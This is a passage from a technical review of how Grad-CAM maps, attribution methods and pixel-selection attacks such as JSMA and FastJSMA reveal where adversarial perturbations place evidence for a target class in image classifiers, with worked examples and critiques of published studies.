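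Prakash and colleagues needed to find the object in an image that might be under attack, so the top class might be wrong. They therefore averaged the maps of several top-ranked classes, with the most weight on the highest. The averaged map is useful for finding the dog, but unsuitable for finding the evidence for "airliner", because it combines evidence for both classes.

They also found that the classifier assigned 38 per cent of attacked images to the class it had ranked second for the clean image, and that this class was often a synonym or close relative of the original. The choice of target probably affects the background share. In a clean photograph of a dog, the map for "wolf" would presumably already cover the dog, so an attack could succeed by strengthening that existing evidence. An attack targeting "airliner" has less evidence to strengthen. Background shares for similar and dissimilar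 targets should therefore not be averaged together without first checking whether they differ.

### Logit or probability

Grad-CAM's definition uses the logit, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports that some implementations use the probability instead. The two can highlight different regions. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that, before ReLU, the probability map for class c is

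p_c · Σₖ pₖ(M_c − Mₖ)

where the sum runs over all other classes k, pₖ is the probability of class k and Mₖ is its logit map. The probability map thus shows where the evidence for "airliner" exceeds the evidence for its competitors. With only two classes it reduces to p_airliner · p_dog · (M_airliner − M_dog), which has the same pattern as the map of the airliner's lead. Cai gives an example in which the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights a boxer dog in the same picture, while the probability map leaves the boxer out.

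The drawback is that the factor p_airliner · p_dog changes the map's strength for reasons unrelated to location. If the airliner logit trails by 10 before the attack and leads by 4 after it, the factor rises from about 0.000045 to about 0.018, which makes the raw map of the attacked image nearly 400 times as strong. At very high confidence, the factor approaches zero again. In an example from Cai, a ResNet-18 classified a picture of an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability map failed to highlight the animal. Targeted attacks often reach high confidence too, and the "airliner" attack by Selvaraju and colleagues exceeded 0.9999.

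To avoid the vanishing factor while still comparing classes, Cai takes the gradient of the logit plus the logarithm of the probability. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) instead uses gradients in Grad-CAM that represent why the network predicted one class rather than another. The contrastive version of Grad-CAM in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) takes gradients of the softmax output and removes every ReLU. For an attack, the simplest version subtracts the dog's logit map from the airliner's. In a network with pooling, the values in the resulting map add up exactly to the airliner's lead over the dog, apart from a constant.

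### Negative values

ReLU removes every cell that lowers the airliner logit. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this with a localisation test on ImageNet, where they drew a box around the brightest region and compared it with the true box around the object. The error rate was 59.65 per cent with ReLU and 74.98 per cent without it. This is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects but a weaker one here, because a map scores well on the test when its heat falls on the object, and whether the heat belongs there is the question under study. Draelos and Carin similarly object to judging explanations by their overlap with objects, since a network may identify a train by its tracks.

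If the negative values are kept, a region's share of the total can exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero. In the HiResCAM example, the dog contributes 12 of a total of 8, or 150 per cent, and the grass contributes −4, or −50 per cent. Reporting the positive and negative sums for each region separately is clearer. Reversing the sign of the gradients and applying ReLU as usual gives a map of the negative part alone. Selvaraju and colleagues use such maps to show which regions count against a class.

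### Subtracting the clean image's map

An example shows how much the clean image's map matters as a baseline. Suppose the network ends in pooling and the top-right cell holds a strip of sky that already counted towards "airliner" before the attack. For simplicity, let b be zero.

| Cell | Airliner map, clean | Airliner map, attacked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (dog) | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Top right (sky) | 3 | 5 | +2 |
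| Bottom left (grass) | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Bottom right (grass) | −1 | 1 | +2 |
| Airliner logit | 2 | 14 | +12 |

The background share depends on what the researcher computes from these numbers:

| Calculation | Background share |
|---|---|
| Attacked map alone | 50% |
| Attacked map minus clean map | 42% |
| The same, with ReLU applied to each map first | 36% |
| The same, with ReLU applied and each map divided by its maximum first | 0% |

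Of these figures, only the 42 per cent measures the background's share of the rise in the logit. Using the attacked map alone wrongly attributes to the attack 3 points that the sky already contributed beforehand. Applying ReLU before subtracting misses half of the gain in the bottom-right cell, because that cell started below zero. Dividing each map by its maximum distorts the result most, because the sky's value falls from 1 to 0.71 even though its contribution rose from 3 to 5, and this apparent loss cancels the gains in the grass. Subtracting two heatmaps as plotting software usually produces them, with ReLU and scaling already applied, is therefore not a valid baseline correction.

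*Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) also compares the weighted feature maps of clean and attacked images before they are summed into a class activation map, and reports obvious discrepancies. Comparing the maps separately can reveal changes that would cancel out in the sum, such as a rise in one map and a fall in another.

### Cells are not pixels

Even the exact split assigns the logit to cells of a coarse grid. As Jalwana and colleagues point out, the last feature maps of a ResNet measure 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so interpolation produces 99.9 per cent of the values in the enlarged heatmap. Each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. If a square object 120 pixels wide is centred in the image, 9 of the 49 cells lie wholly inside it, 24 lie wholly outside and 16 straddle its edge. How the researcher assigns those 16 can decide the result.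 Interpolation adds to the uncertainty by spreading heat from cells on the object into the neighbouring background. It is safer to compute the share on the original grid and split the heat in each straddling cell between object and background according to the fraction of the cell's area that the mask covers.

Jalwana and colleagues get finer maps by running the network on enlarged copies of the image, up to about 1,000 pixels on a side, and averaging the activations and gradients. Their algorithm uses only the copies for which the network's prediction is unchanged. This may exclude many copies of an attacked image, because enlargement can weaken a perturbation computed for a different size.

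Each cell also depends on far more of the image than the square it covers, a more serious problem that a finer grid would not solve. The region that can influence a cell is its receptive field. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this field is 196 pixels wide (unless the image edge cuts it off), so one cell can depend on most of a 224-pixel image, and changes to the dog alone can produce heat over unchanged grass.

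Taimeskhanov and colleagues' blocked network shows the size of this effect. The lowest row of cells still connected to the output was the fifth of 14, which covers pixel rows 65 to 80, but the receptive fields of those cells extended down to pixel row 170. HiResCAM left everything below row 88 blank, or 61 per cent of the picture, although only 24 per cent had no influence on the output. The 37 per cent in between could influence the output, but the effect of those pixels appeared as heat higher up.

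Earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, which would help to locate the evidence for a class. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps localise the class progressively less well at earlier layers of VGG-16, and fail to localise it in earlier blocks of a 200-layer ResNet that have a different grid size. That judgement again rests partly on whether the heat falls on the object. However, Jalwana and colleagues, citing earlier work, also describe early-layer features as insensitive to class, and a map that looks much the same for "dog" and "airliner" cannot show where the evidence for either lies. At these layers, the logit also cannot be split exactly into contributions from each cell, because further non-linear layers lie between it and the feature maps.

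## What Grad-CAM studies of attacked images have found

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a photograph of a dog "airliner". Locating the evidence for "airliner" requires Grad-CAM maps for that class on both the clean and attacked images, and a mask of the dog. Most of the studies below have only some of these. Some map the original class instead of the target class, some compare two maps without checking whether the heat moved onto or off the object, and some show only a few selected pictures. Their results also seem to conflict, since the heat stays on the object in some studies and moves in others. This is probably partly because the maps are not all for the same class.

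### Maps of the original class

When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they tested it on adversarial images. They attacked VGG-16 so that it gave a probability above 0.9999 to a class absent from the picture. Their published example is a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, with "airliner" as the target class. The attack cut the probability of "boxer" from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and left "tiger cat" at 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

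The heat could stay on the animals because each map is computed from a class's logit, and a class's probability can fall nearly to zero without a large drop in its logit. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. These figures imply that the logit for "airliner" was about 46 higher than the one for "boxer" and about 37 higher than the one for "tiger cat". A large enough rise in the airliner logit alone could produce both differences.

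In this case, the attack must also have changed the logit for "boxer", "tiger cat" or both by more than 4 points, because "boxer" was ahead on the clean image and almost 9 points behind on the attacked one. The maps don't show this because each is scaled to its own maximum, which hides any loss of strength.

Selvaraju and colleagues did not show a map for the target class, "airliner", so we can't tell from their example which parts of the image supported it. For the same network's ordinary mistakes, they mapped both the correct class and the wrongly predicted one. Doing the same for the attacked photograph would have shown whether the evidence for "airliner" lay on the animals or around them.

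By contrast, *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* reports that attacking a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent (PGD) strongly distorted the maps for the original class. PGD takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the perturbation within an L-infinity budget.

The difference may arise because their formulas take the gradient of the probability, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues used the gradient of the logit. According to Cai's formula for probability maps, if "dog" and "airliner" share nearly all the probability, the dog map before ReLU is proportional to M_dog − M_airliner, where M is the logit map. Suppose a cell on the dog's head contributes 5 points to the dog logit both before and after the attack, while its contribution to the airliner logit rises from 1 to 8. M_dog − M_airliner then falls from 4 to −3 at that cell, so ReLU sets the cell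 to zero in the probability map even though its contribution to the dog logit hasn't changed.

If the code followed the printed formulas, some of the "lost attention" may therefore reflect new evidence for the wrong class, while the evidence for the right class remains. The two studies also used different networks, attacks and image sizes, any of which could contribute to the difference.

### How far the heat moves

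Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, measured how the heat moved on a much larger set of images. They took the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that Inception-v3 classified correctly and attacked each with one gradient sign step towards the class the network considered least likely. The attack had a target class, but they counted any change of label as a success, and the label changed on 74.1 per cent of the images.

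Grad-CAM produces an 8 by 8 grid for this network. Wu and colleagues selected the same number of cells with the highest values from the clean and attacked maps, then divided the number of cells in both sets by the number in at least one set. This ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no shared cells. The last three columns below give the approximate numbers of shared cells, calculated from their average IoUs, and the number expected by chance.

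| Hottest cells kept | IoU, label changed | IoU, label unchanged | Shared cells, label changed | Shared cells, label unchanged | Shared cells by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 15.1 | 17.3 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 24.2 | 26.8 | 14.1 |

Even when the label changed, nearly three of the five hottest cells in the Grad-CAM heatmap stayed the same. Wu and colleagues emphasise the difference between successful and failed attacks, and suggest that successful perturbations mislead the network by diverting and scattering its attention. They report that LIME, another attribution method, gave consistent results.

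But the gap may be partly due to which class was mapped. Wu and colleagues treat attention as support for the network's most confident output, which suggests that they mapped the top class each time. If so, the maps from before and after a failed attack would both show the evidence for "dog", but the map from after a successful attack would show the evidence for the new class. Some of the lower overlap could therefore appear even if the attack had not moved the evidence for either class.

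A third round of the attack also moved the heat without changing many more labels. The share of images with a changed label rose from 74.1 per cent after one round to 96.8 per cent after two and 98.1 per cent after three. For these images, the average overlap with the clean map fell from 0.451 to 0.277 and then 0.209. By the third round, some of the attacked images also looked different from the originals.

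None of these figures shows whether the heat moved onto the background. Heat that moves from a dog's head to its legs lowers the overlap just as heat that moves onto the grass does. Wu and colleagues compared maps with the boxes around the labelled objects, but only for the clean images. They set each map's threshold so that the hot area was as large as the box. The average IoU was 0.647 for images whose label the attack later changed and 0.701 for the others, so roughly 79 and 82 per cent of the hot area lay inside the box. Repeating the comparison with target-class maps of the attacked images would have approximated the background share, although the corners of a box contain some background.

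The clean maps are somewhat related to vulnerability. The attack changed the label of 82.8 per cent of the 5,857 images with an IoU below 0.5, compared with about 72.5 per cent of the rest. Wu and colleagues infer that images are easier to attack when the network does not focus on the object. Object size could produce the same pattern, because an 8 by 8 grid cannot closely match a small box, and Liang and colleagues found that images with small objects are easier to attack.

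Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, also measured how much the maps change, this time for face recognition. They trained five networks to identify 50 people, using face photographs from the VGGFace2 collection that they had aligned and cropped. They attacked ResNet-50 with the untargeted fast gradient sign method and tested all five networks on the attacked images.

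Chakraborty and colleagues compared the clean and attacked heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are that equals 1 when they are identical. Their mean observed dissimilarity is the average of (1 − SSIM)/2 over the test images, so it is 0 when the heatmaps don't change. The table below shows this dissimilarity next to the accuracy they report for images without preprocessing.

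| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Dissimilarity, ε = 0.01 | Dissimilarity, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 70.6% | 0.128 | 0.292 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| Inception-v3 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 25.3% | 0.161 | 0.296 |
| Xception | 92.6% | 92.6% | 56.4% | 0.162 | 0.280 |

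Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that attacks make networks fail by shifting the regions that take part in the decision. Their results make this doubtful, because a heatmap can evidently change a lot without the network giving a wrong answer. At ε = 0.01, the heatmaps had changed on average half as much as at ε = 0.1, but no network's accuracy had fallen by even one percentage point. At ε = 0.1, the heatmaps of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 had changed by almost the same amount, but ResNet-50 still identified 71 per cent of the faces and Inception-v3 only 25 per cent.

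In layer-by-layer maps of one attacked photograph, Chakraborty and colleagues saw background areas light up in Xception, while the hot and cold areas swapped places in Inception-v3. Across their examples, the attack sometimes highlighted the background and at other times enlarged or shrank the hot region, and they could not predict which. They did not measure how often the background lit up, and tightly cropped faces leave little background. The attack was untargeted, so there was no chosen class to map.

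### Where the heat for the target class falls

The wrong-class maps in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* are more relevant to the evidence claim. Under PGD, the attacked image's map for the wrong class came to resemble the clean image's map for the original class. In the running example, the evidence for "airliner" would appear where the evidence for "dog" had been, presumably on the dog. The paper describes PGD as leaving the region of interest intact and changing the activations within it.

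The same network gave different results for the pixel attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The heat for the wrong class moved either towards the changed pixels or away from them, while the map for the original class barely changed. If such an attack changes a pixel in the grass and the heat moves towards it, the map will highlight the background because the changed pixel happens to be there.

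Both observations come from selected pictures, and the paper does not specify whether the attacks were targeted. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the object usually fills much of the frame, which leaves little background for the heat to move into. Still, the two attacks show that a finding about one attack method does not apply to another, even on the same network.

*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* examines targeted attacks in more detail. The researchers scored each grid cell, 13 pixels wide, by removing its perturbation. For cell i, they computed

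promotion = Zₜ(x′) − Zₜ(x′ − δᵢ)

suppression = Z₀(x′ − δᵢ) − Z₀(x′)

where x′ is the attacked image, δᵢ the perturbation in cell i, Zₜ the target-class logit and Z₀ the original-class logit. Promotion is how much the cell's perturbation raises the target logit, and suppression is how much it lowers the original one. The promotion-suppression ratio is then

r = log₂(promotion / suppression)

Suppose removing the perturbation from one patch of grass lowers the airliner logit by 2 and raises the dog logit by 0.5. Then r is log₂(2/0.5), or 2. The researchers call a cell promotion-dominated if r is above 1, meaning that promotion is more than twice as large as suppression. They call it suppression-dominated if r is below −1, and balanced if r is in between.

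These scores describe the perturbation's effect, not just its size, but adding them up over the grass doesn't give the background's contribution. The effects of different cells interact, and the method replaces negative values with a tiny positive number, so a cell that weakens the attack looks almost neutral.

The researchers then compared the ratios with class activation maps. In one example, the Carlini-Wagner attack made a network classify a badger as a computer. They mapped both classes on the clean and attacked images, and scaled all four maps by the same maximum to make their strengths comparable. The attack weakened the main "badger" region. The "computer" map already marked a region of the clean image, and the attack strengthened that region.

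A targeted attack may therefore work by amplifying any weak evidence for the target class already in the picture. If so, the photograph and the target would determine whether that evidence lies in the background.

The researchers also attacked a photograph of a Japanese spaniel with "bullfrog", "acoustic guitar" and "desktop computer" as targets. For "bullfrog", the suppression-dominated cells lay on the spaniel's face, while the promotion-dominated cells matched the "bullfrog" map. With the other two targets, the promotion-dominated cells changed to match the new class. An attack on one photograph could therefore rely on the background for one target and on the object for another. When the "before" and "after" maps overlapped heavily, most cells were balanced, meaning that the same perturbation weakened one class and strengthened the other.

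The researchers also tried confining an attack to the region that supported the original class. The confined attack needed a much stronger perturbation to turn a "flatworm" into a "knot", with the highest value on a map of the distortion rising from 0.25 to 1.2. They attribute this to the evidence for the target class lying in a different region. They didn't compare that region with an object mask, so it could be the background or another part of the flatworm.

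The same limitation applies to the study's large-scale scores for how much of the perturbation falls inside the hottest region of a map. For the target class, the researchers got similar scores with class activation maps, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM), and RISE, which finds important regions by covering random parts of the image. These scores don't show whether the perturbation or the hot region lies on the object, so they would be as high if both lay on the grass as if both lay on the dog.

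The researchers also used network dissection, which matches individual feature maps to labelled concepts such as "blue" or "airplane". The results suggest how a background might contribute to a target class. In an attack that changed the network's classification from airliner to seashore, a feature map for blue responded to both the clean and the attacked image. The researchers point out that blue suits both the sky behind an airliner and the sea. In a deeper layer, the attack weakened the response for "airplane" and strengthened the one for "beach". The attack could apparently reuse a feature from the original background, but "seashore" is itself a scene, so the same may not be true of a target such as "bullfrog". The statistical analysis of such features across a whole dataset used untargeted PGD.

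### Patches and objects added to the picture

Grad-CAM heat on the background is clearest in attacks that add something visible to the image. *SentiNet* (2018) proposes a defence that uses Grad-CAM to locate adversarial patches, which are small, conspicuous patterns that make a classifier output a chosen class, such as "toaster". When the researchers tried to draw the heat elsewhere with local noise, it appeared close to the noise. They also could not shrink the hot region without weakening the attack, although they did manage to alter Grad-CAM maps deliberately by other means. If an attacker puts the patch on the grass, the heat for "toaster" should also be on the grass, because that is where the attacker added the evidence for that class.

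*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* does something similar with a whole object, the carrier. The researchers added it so that targeted attacks would leave a picture's main subject undamaged. They paired 20 subjects, including dogs, cats, a teapot and a backpack, with 30 ImageNet target classes, for 600 combinations.

Each combination had three kinds of carrier. A non-target carrier belongs to another class with a similar shape or function, such as a balloon for "airliner" or a minivan for "ambulance". A target carrier is an example of the target class. A hybrid carrier belongs to the other class but has some features of the target, such as the yellow of a school bus on another vehicle.

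An image generator called FLUX produces the pictures in 50 steps that gradually remove noise. The researchers combined it with the attack in three ways:

- **Compositing:** FLUX generates a background with the carrier, and the researchers paste the subject onto it. They then return the finished picture to a partly noisy state and repeat the last 15 steps. At each of these steps, they add the gradient of the loss that ResNet-50 assigns to the target class.
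- **Inpainting first:** FLUX redraws the background around the original subject, with the carrier in it. The attack then proceeds as for compositing.
- **Joint inpainting:** The attack takes place during the last 15 steps of redrawing the background. After each step, FLUX restores the subject's region from the source picture, so most of the visible change has to occur in the background.

The researchers used three kinds of carrier and three methods for each of the 600 combinations, which produced 5,400 attacked images. They computed the gradients with ResNet-50, then tested the images on it and five other classifiers. The table leaves out hybrid carriers because the two inpainting methods often failed to give them the intended features.

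| Method | Carrier | ResNet-50 outputs the target class | Other classifiers rank the target in their top five | ResNet-50 ranks the target in its top five before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | None | 93.3% | 2.2% | Not given |
| Compositing | Non-target | 96.5% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Compositing | Target | 98.0% | 34.2% | 25.0% |
| Inpainting first | Non-target | 95.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
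| Inpainting first | Target | 99.7% | 52.1% | 46.3% |
| Joint inpainting | Non-target | 29.7% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Joint inpainting | Target | 74.2% | 55.1% | 46.7% |

On ResNet-50, a carrier makes little difference to the attack, which reaches the target class 93.3 per cent of the time without one. A carrier makes a bigger difference on the other classifiers, but mainly when it is an example of the target class, and much of that gain comes from the object itself. Averaged over the three methods, the other classifiers ranked the target in their top five for 36 per cent of the images with a target carrier before the attack and 47 per cent after it. For non-target carriers, the figure rose from about 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

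The researchers computed target-class Grad-CAM maps from the last block of ResNet-50 and published examples for two combinations. In the first, the subject is a teapot, the target is "castle", and the carrier is a castle. With compositing, the strongest heat lay mainly on the castle in the background. With joint inpainting, the hot region was more central and lay over a castle-like structure. With inpainting first, the heat favoured the background but was more spread out.

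In the second combination, the subject is a cat, the target is "ambulance" and the carrier is a minivan. With inpainting first, ResNet-50 gave "ambulance" a probability of 97.8 per cent, and the strongest heat fell on the minivan. With joint inpainting, the heat also fell mostly on the minivan, although "ambulance" ranked only third. With compositing, the pasted cat largely hid the minivan. The heat can therefore fall on the carrier whether or not the attack succeeds.

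The researchers state that they used the maps only to show locations, and that the maps do not establish a causal contribution. They tested causation separately by painting over the carrier. They published the maps of the attacked images without clean maps, so for the teapot, readers cannot separate the attack's effect from that of the castle in the background. Suppose the castle contributed 8 points to the castle logit before the attack, and the attack then added 4 points on the teapot and 2 on the castle. The attacked map would put 10 of the 14 points, or 71 per cent, on the castle, although two-thirds of the increase came from the teapot.

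ResNet-50's unscaled maps split the rise in the target logit exactly across locations. The researchers also had the clean images and subject masks, so they had what they needed to compute the background's share of the rise for all 600 combinations.

Even that figure would be weak evidence about ordinary small perturbations. When a picture contains both a teapot and a castle, a classifier that outputs "castle" is partly right. Human judges still considered the subject to be the main content in 5,398 of the 5,400 attacked images, but ImageNet classifiers have to choose one label even for images with several objects. A perturbation of 16/255 spread over a dog on grass doesn't add a recognisable aircraft, so the classifier must be responding to a pattern that means nothing to a person.

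The researchers also chose where to put the carrier, and always put it outside the subject. Grad-CAM heat on the carrier shows that a visible object in the background can supply evidence for the target class, as expected of any classifier that recognises objects. The question is whether a small perturbation computed over the whole image also relies on the background, even though nothing confines it there.

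### Sorting the studies by claim

Most of these studies are relevant to the evidence claim or to none of the four. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* is the main exception. Its overlap scores are relevant to placement, although they measure overlap with the hot region instead of an object mask. Its experiment that removes the perturbation from one cell is a small necessity test, but it records logits instead of the predicted class. Its confined "flatworm" attack resembles a sufficiency test, but it tests the region that supports the original class.

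| Study | Network and images | Attack | Class mapped | Type of result | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | VGG-16, one published ImageNet example | Targeted | Original | Selected picture | None, because there is no target-class map |
| *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* | ResNet, a few CIFAR-10 pictures | PGD and pixel attack, not specified as targeted or untargeted | Original and wrong class | Selected pictures | Evidence: on the original region for PGD, variable for the pixel attack |
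| Wu and colleagues | Inception-v3, 38,245 ImageNet images | Aimed at the least likely class, with any label change counted as success | Apparently the top class | Measurement | None directly, because the overlap has no direction |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Five networks, faces of 50 people | Untargeted | Not specified | Measurement and selected pictures | None, because there is no target class |
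| *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* | ResNet-101 and Inception-v3, 5,000 ImageNet examples | Targeted | Original and target | Measurement and selected pictures | Placement and evidence, with partial tests of sufficiency and necessity, all without an object mask |
| *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* | ResNet-50, maps for two of 600 combinations | Targeted, with an added object | Target | Selected pictures | Evidence: often on the added object |

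## Selecting the pixels and features that carry the attack

A Grad-CAM map gives every location a value, but a much smaller set of changes may be enough to make the classifier output "airliner". Feature selection searches for that set. The features can be input pixels or regions, in which case an object mask shows directly whether each one lies on the dog or on the grass. They can also be internal channels or neurons, which are harder to locate in the picture because the network computes their activations from the whole of it.

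Of the five studies below, only *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the selected pixels lie outside the object. It uses clean images and judges location from example pictures and a heatmap, not object masks. The other four report success rates, accuracies or changes in explanations. None of the five therefore measures what share of a targeted attack lies in the background.

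### Choosing pixels by their derivatives

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built a targeted attack around a rule for selecting pixels. Later papers call it the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one entry for each combination of class and pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the class's score changes as the pixel gets brighter. For pixel i and target class t, the rule uses two numbers:

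a = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

b = Σⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, summed over every class j except t

A pixel's score is a · |b| if a is positive and b is negative, and zero otherwise. A high score means that brightening the pixel raises the classifier's output for the target class and lowers the combined output for the other classes.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the algorithm adds the a and b values of each pair of pixels and picks the pair with the largest product of a and |b|. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a score of 26.55. The second pixel slightly lowers the target score, so a selected pixel is not necessarily evidence for the target.

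The algorithm sets the chosen pair of pixels to full brightness, removes both from the search and recomputes the derivatives. It repeats this with new pairs until the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches its pixel limit. It never reverses a change, so the final set can include pixels that later changes made unnecessary.

Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives just before the softmax, because the softmax produces extreme values. This also keeps the second condition from being redundant. Probabilities add up to 1, so with probabilities b would always equal −a, and the rule would pick the pixels that raise the target's probability fastest. With logits, a does not determine b, but b still gives all the other classes equal weight. On ImageNet, a pixel could therefore score well by lowering the logits of hundreds of irrelevant classes while leaving the "dog" logit unchanged.

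The tests used LeNet, an early convolutional network, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images measuring 28 by 28 pixels. Papernot and colleagues tried to make LeNet classify each of 30,000 images as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10 per cent of them, and the successful attacks changed an average of 4.02 per cent of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. A version that darkens pixels succeeded in 64.7 per cent of 9,000 attempts.

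On MNIST, attacks that brighten pixels succeed more often than attacks that darken them, but this gap does not show that attacks rely on the background. The digits are white on black, so brightening mostly changes pixels off the strokes, while darkening can only erase ink. The attack imposes this restriction, so it does not reveal which pixels the network is most sensitive to. The black area around a digit is also part of its shape, since filling the gaps in a 3 makes an 8, whereas the grass around a dog does not define the dog's shape. Papernot and colleagues attribute the lower success of darkening to the information lost when ink disappears.

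They also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. Some pairs of digits needed more changed pixels than others, mainly to leave the original class. The number of pixels then needed to reach the target class was similar across pairs. In the harder cases, therefore, many of the selected pixels helped to lower the probability of the original digit.

### A faster version for photographs

JSMA is impractical for photographs because it compares pairs of pixels, and a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients. The suppression gradient lowers the current class's score and can also raise the score of one candidate class. The excitation gradient lowers the current class's score and raises the scores of all the others. The method divides each gradient by its average absolute value,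 multiplies the suppression gradient by the number of classes, and adds the two. It then changes the pixels with the largest totals, one at a time.

Gao and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-18, using an untargeted form of JSMA:

| Images | Pixels changed | Success, random pixels | Success, JSMA | Success, FastJSMA | Time per image, JSMA | Time per image, FastJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
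| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 1,024 | 7.55% | 43.79% | 43.98% | 11,769 µs | 339 µs |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 1,024 | 15.31% | 43.87% | 45.30% | 61,166 µs | 751 µs |
| ImageNet | 196 of 50,176 | 2.97% | Out of memory | 54.89% | Out of memory | 7,908 µs |

The paper gives the share of pixels changed as about 0.78 per cent of the picture in each case, but 196 pixels is 0.39 per cent of an ImageNet picture. A weighted version of JSMA had higher success rates on the two smaller datasets, 51.56 and 49.78 per cent, but took almost as long as the original and also ran out of memory on ImageNet.

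FastJSMA may select different pixels from JSMA even though their success rates are similar. JSMA multiplies a pixel pair's effect on the target class by its effect on the other classes, so the pair must both raise the target's score and lower the rest. FastJSMA adds the two gradients instead, so one strong effect is enough. With 1,000 classes, it also gives the suppression gradient 1,000 times the weight of the excitation gradient, which then has almost no influence on the ranking.

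FastJSMA is also untargeted, since it tries several likely wrong classes and accepts any change of label. To study an "airliner" attack, a researcher would have to make "airliner" the only candidate class, count only that label as a success, and compare the 196 pixels with an object mask. If the grass covers 70 per cent of the picture, about 137 of 196 randomly chosen pixels would fall on it.

### Taking the top of an attribution map

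Top-k selection keeps the k largest values in an attribution map. In *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025), each value is the attribution for one colour of a pixel, so the selection may include a pixel's red value but not its blue one. Adding each pixel's three colour attributions before selection makes it simpler to count the selected pixels inside a mask.

The choice of k can reverse the result. Suppose that in a target-class map, 1,000 pixels on the dog have a value of 9, another 9,000 in the grass have a value of 3, and the rest are zero. The top 1,000 pixels all lie on the dog, but 90 per cent of the top 10,000 lie in the grass. If the grass covers 70 per cent of the picture, its enrichment rises from 0 to 1.29 as k increases from 1,000 to 10,000. Reporting the background share for a range of k values would show this dependence.

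Top-k pixel sets from Grad-CAM also look more precise than they are. Each cell in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet covers a square of 1,024 pixels, so the top 1 per cent of an image, about 500 pixels, can come from a single cell and the interpolated values around it.

A high rank does not guarantee a large effect either. Pesce and colleagues used top-k selection to alter an explanation without changing the predicted class. They selected the top features in a picture of the runner-up class and mixed them faintly into the original. With ResNet-18 and the attribution method DeepLIFT SHAP, the top 1 and 5 per cent of features changed the explanation less than random noise did at every mixing strength tested. Larger selections changed it more than noise did, as did selections of every size on a vision transformer.

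The useful test for an attack is to apply the perturbation only at the selected pixels and see whether the classifier still outputs "airliner". Repeating the test with the same number of randomly chosen pixels shows whether the ranking works better than random selection.

### Small sets of pixels that suffice

Carter and colleagues select pixels by testing the classifier's output directly. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels S for which

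f(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value, f is the probability of the predicted class, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search starts with the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the probability least. It then starts again from a fully masked image and puts the pixels back in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold.

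For the ImageNet pictures, which had 89,401 pixels each, this would take about 4 billion runs of the network per image. Carter and colleagues therefore rank pixels by a gradient and mask 100 at a time. The resulting sets always pass the threshold but may be larger than necessary.

On CIFAR-10, the sets that gave 99 per cent confidence averaged 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels, for three networks. On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed an average of 9.14 per cent of the image, or about 8,200 pixels, for 90 per cent confidence. People could make little use of such sets. Four participants who saw only 5 per cent of the pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

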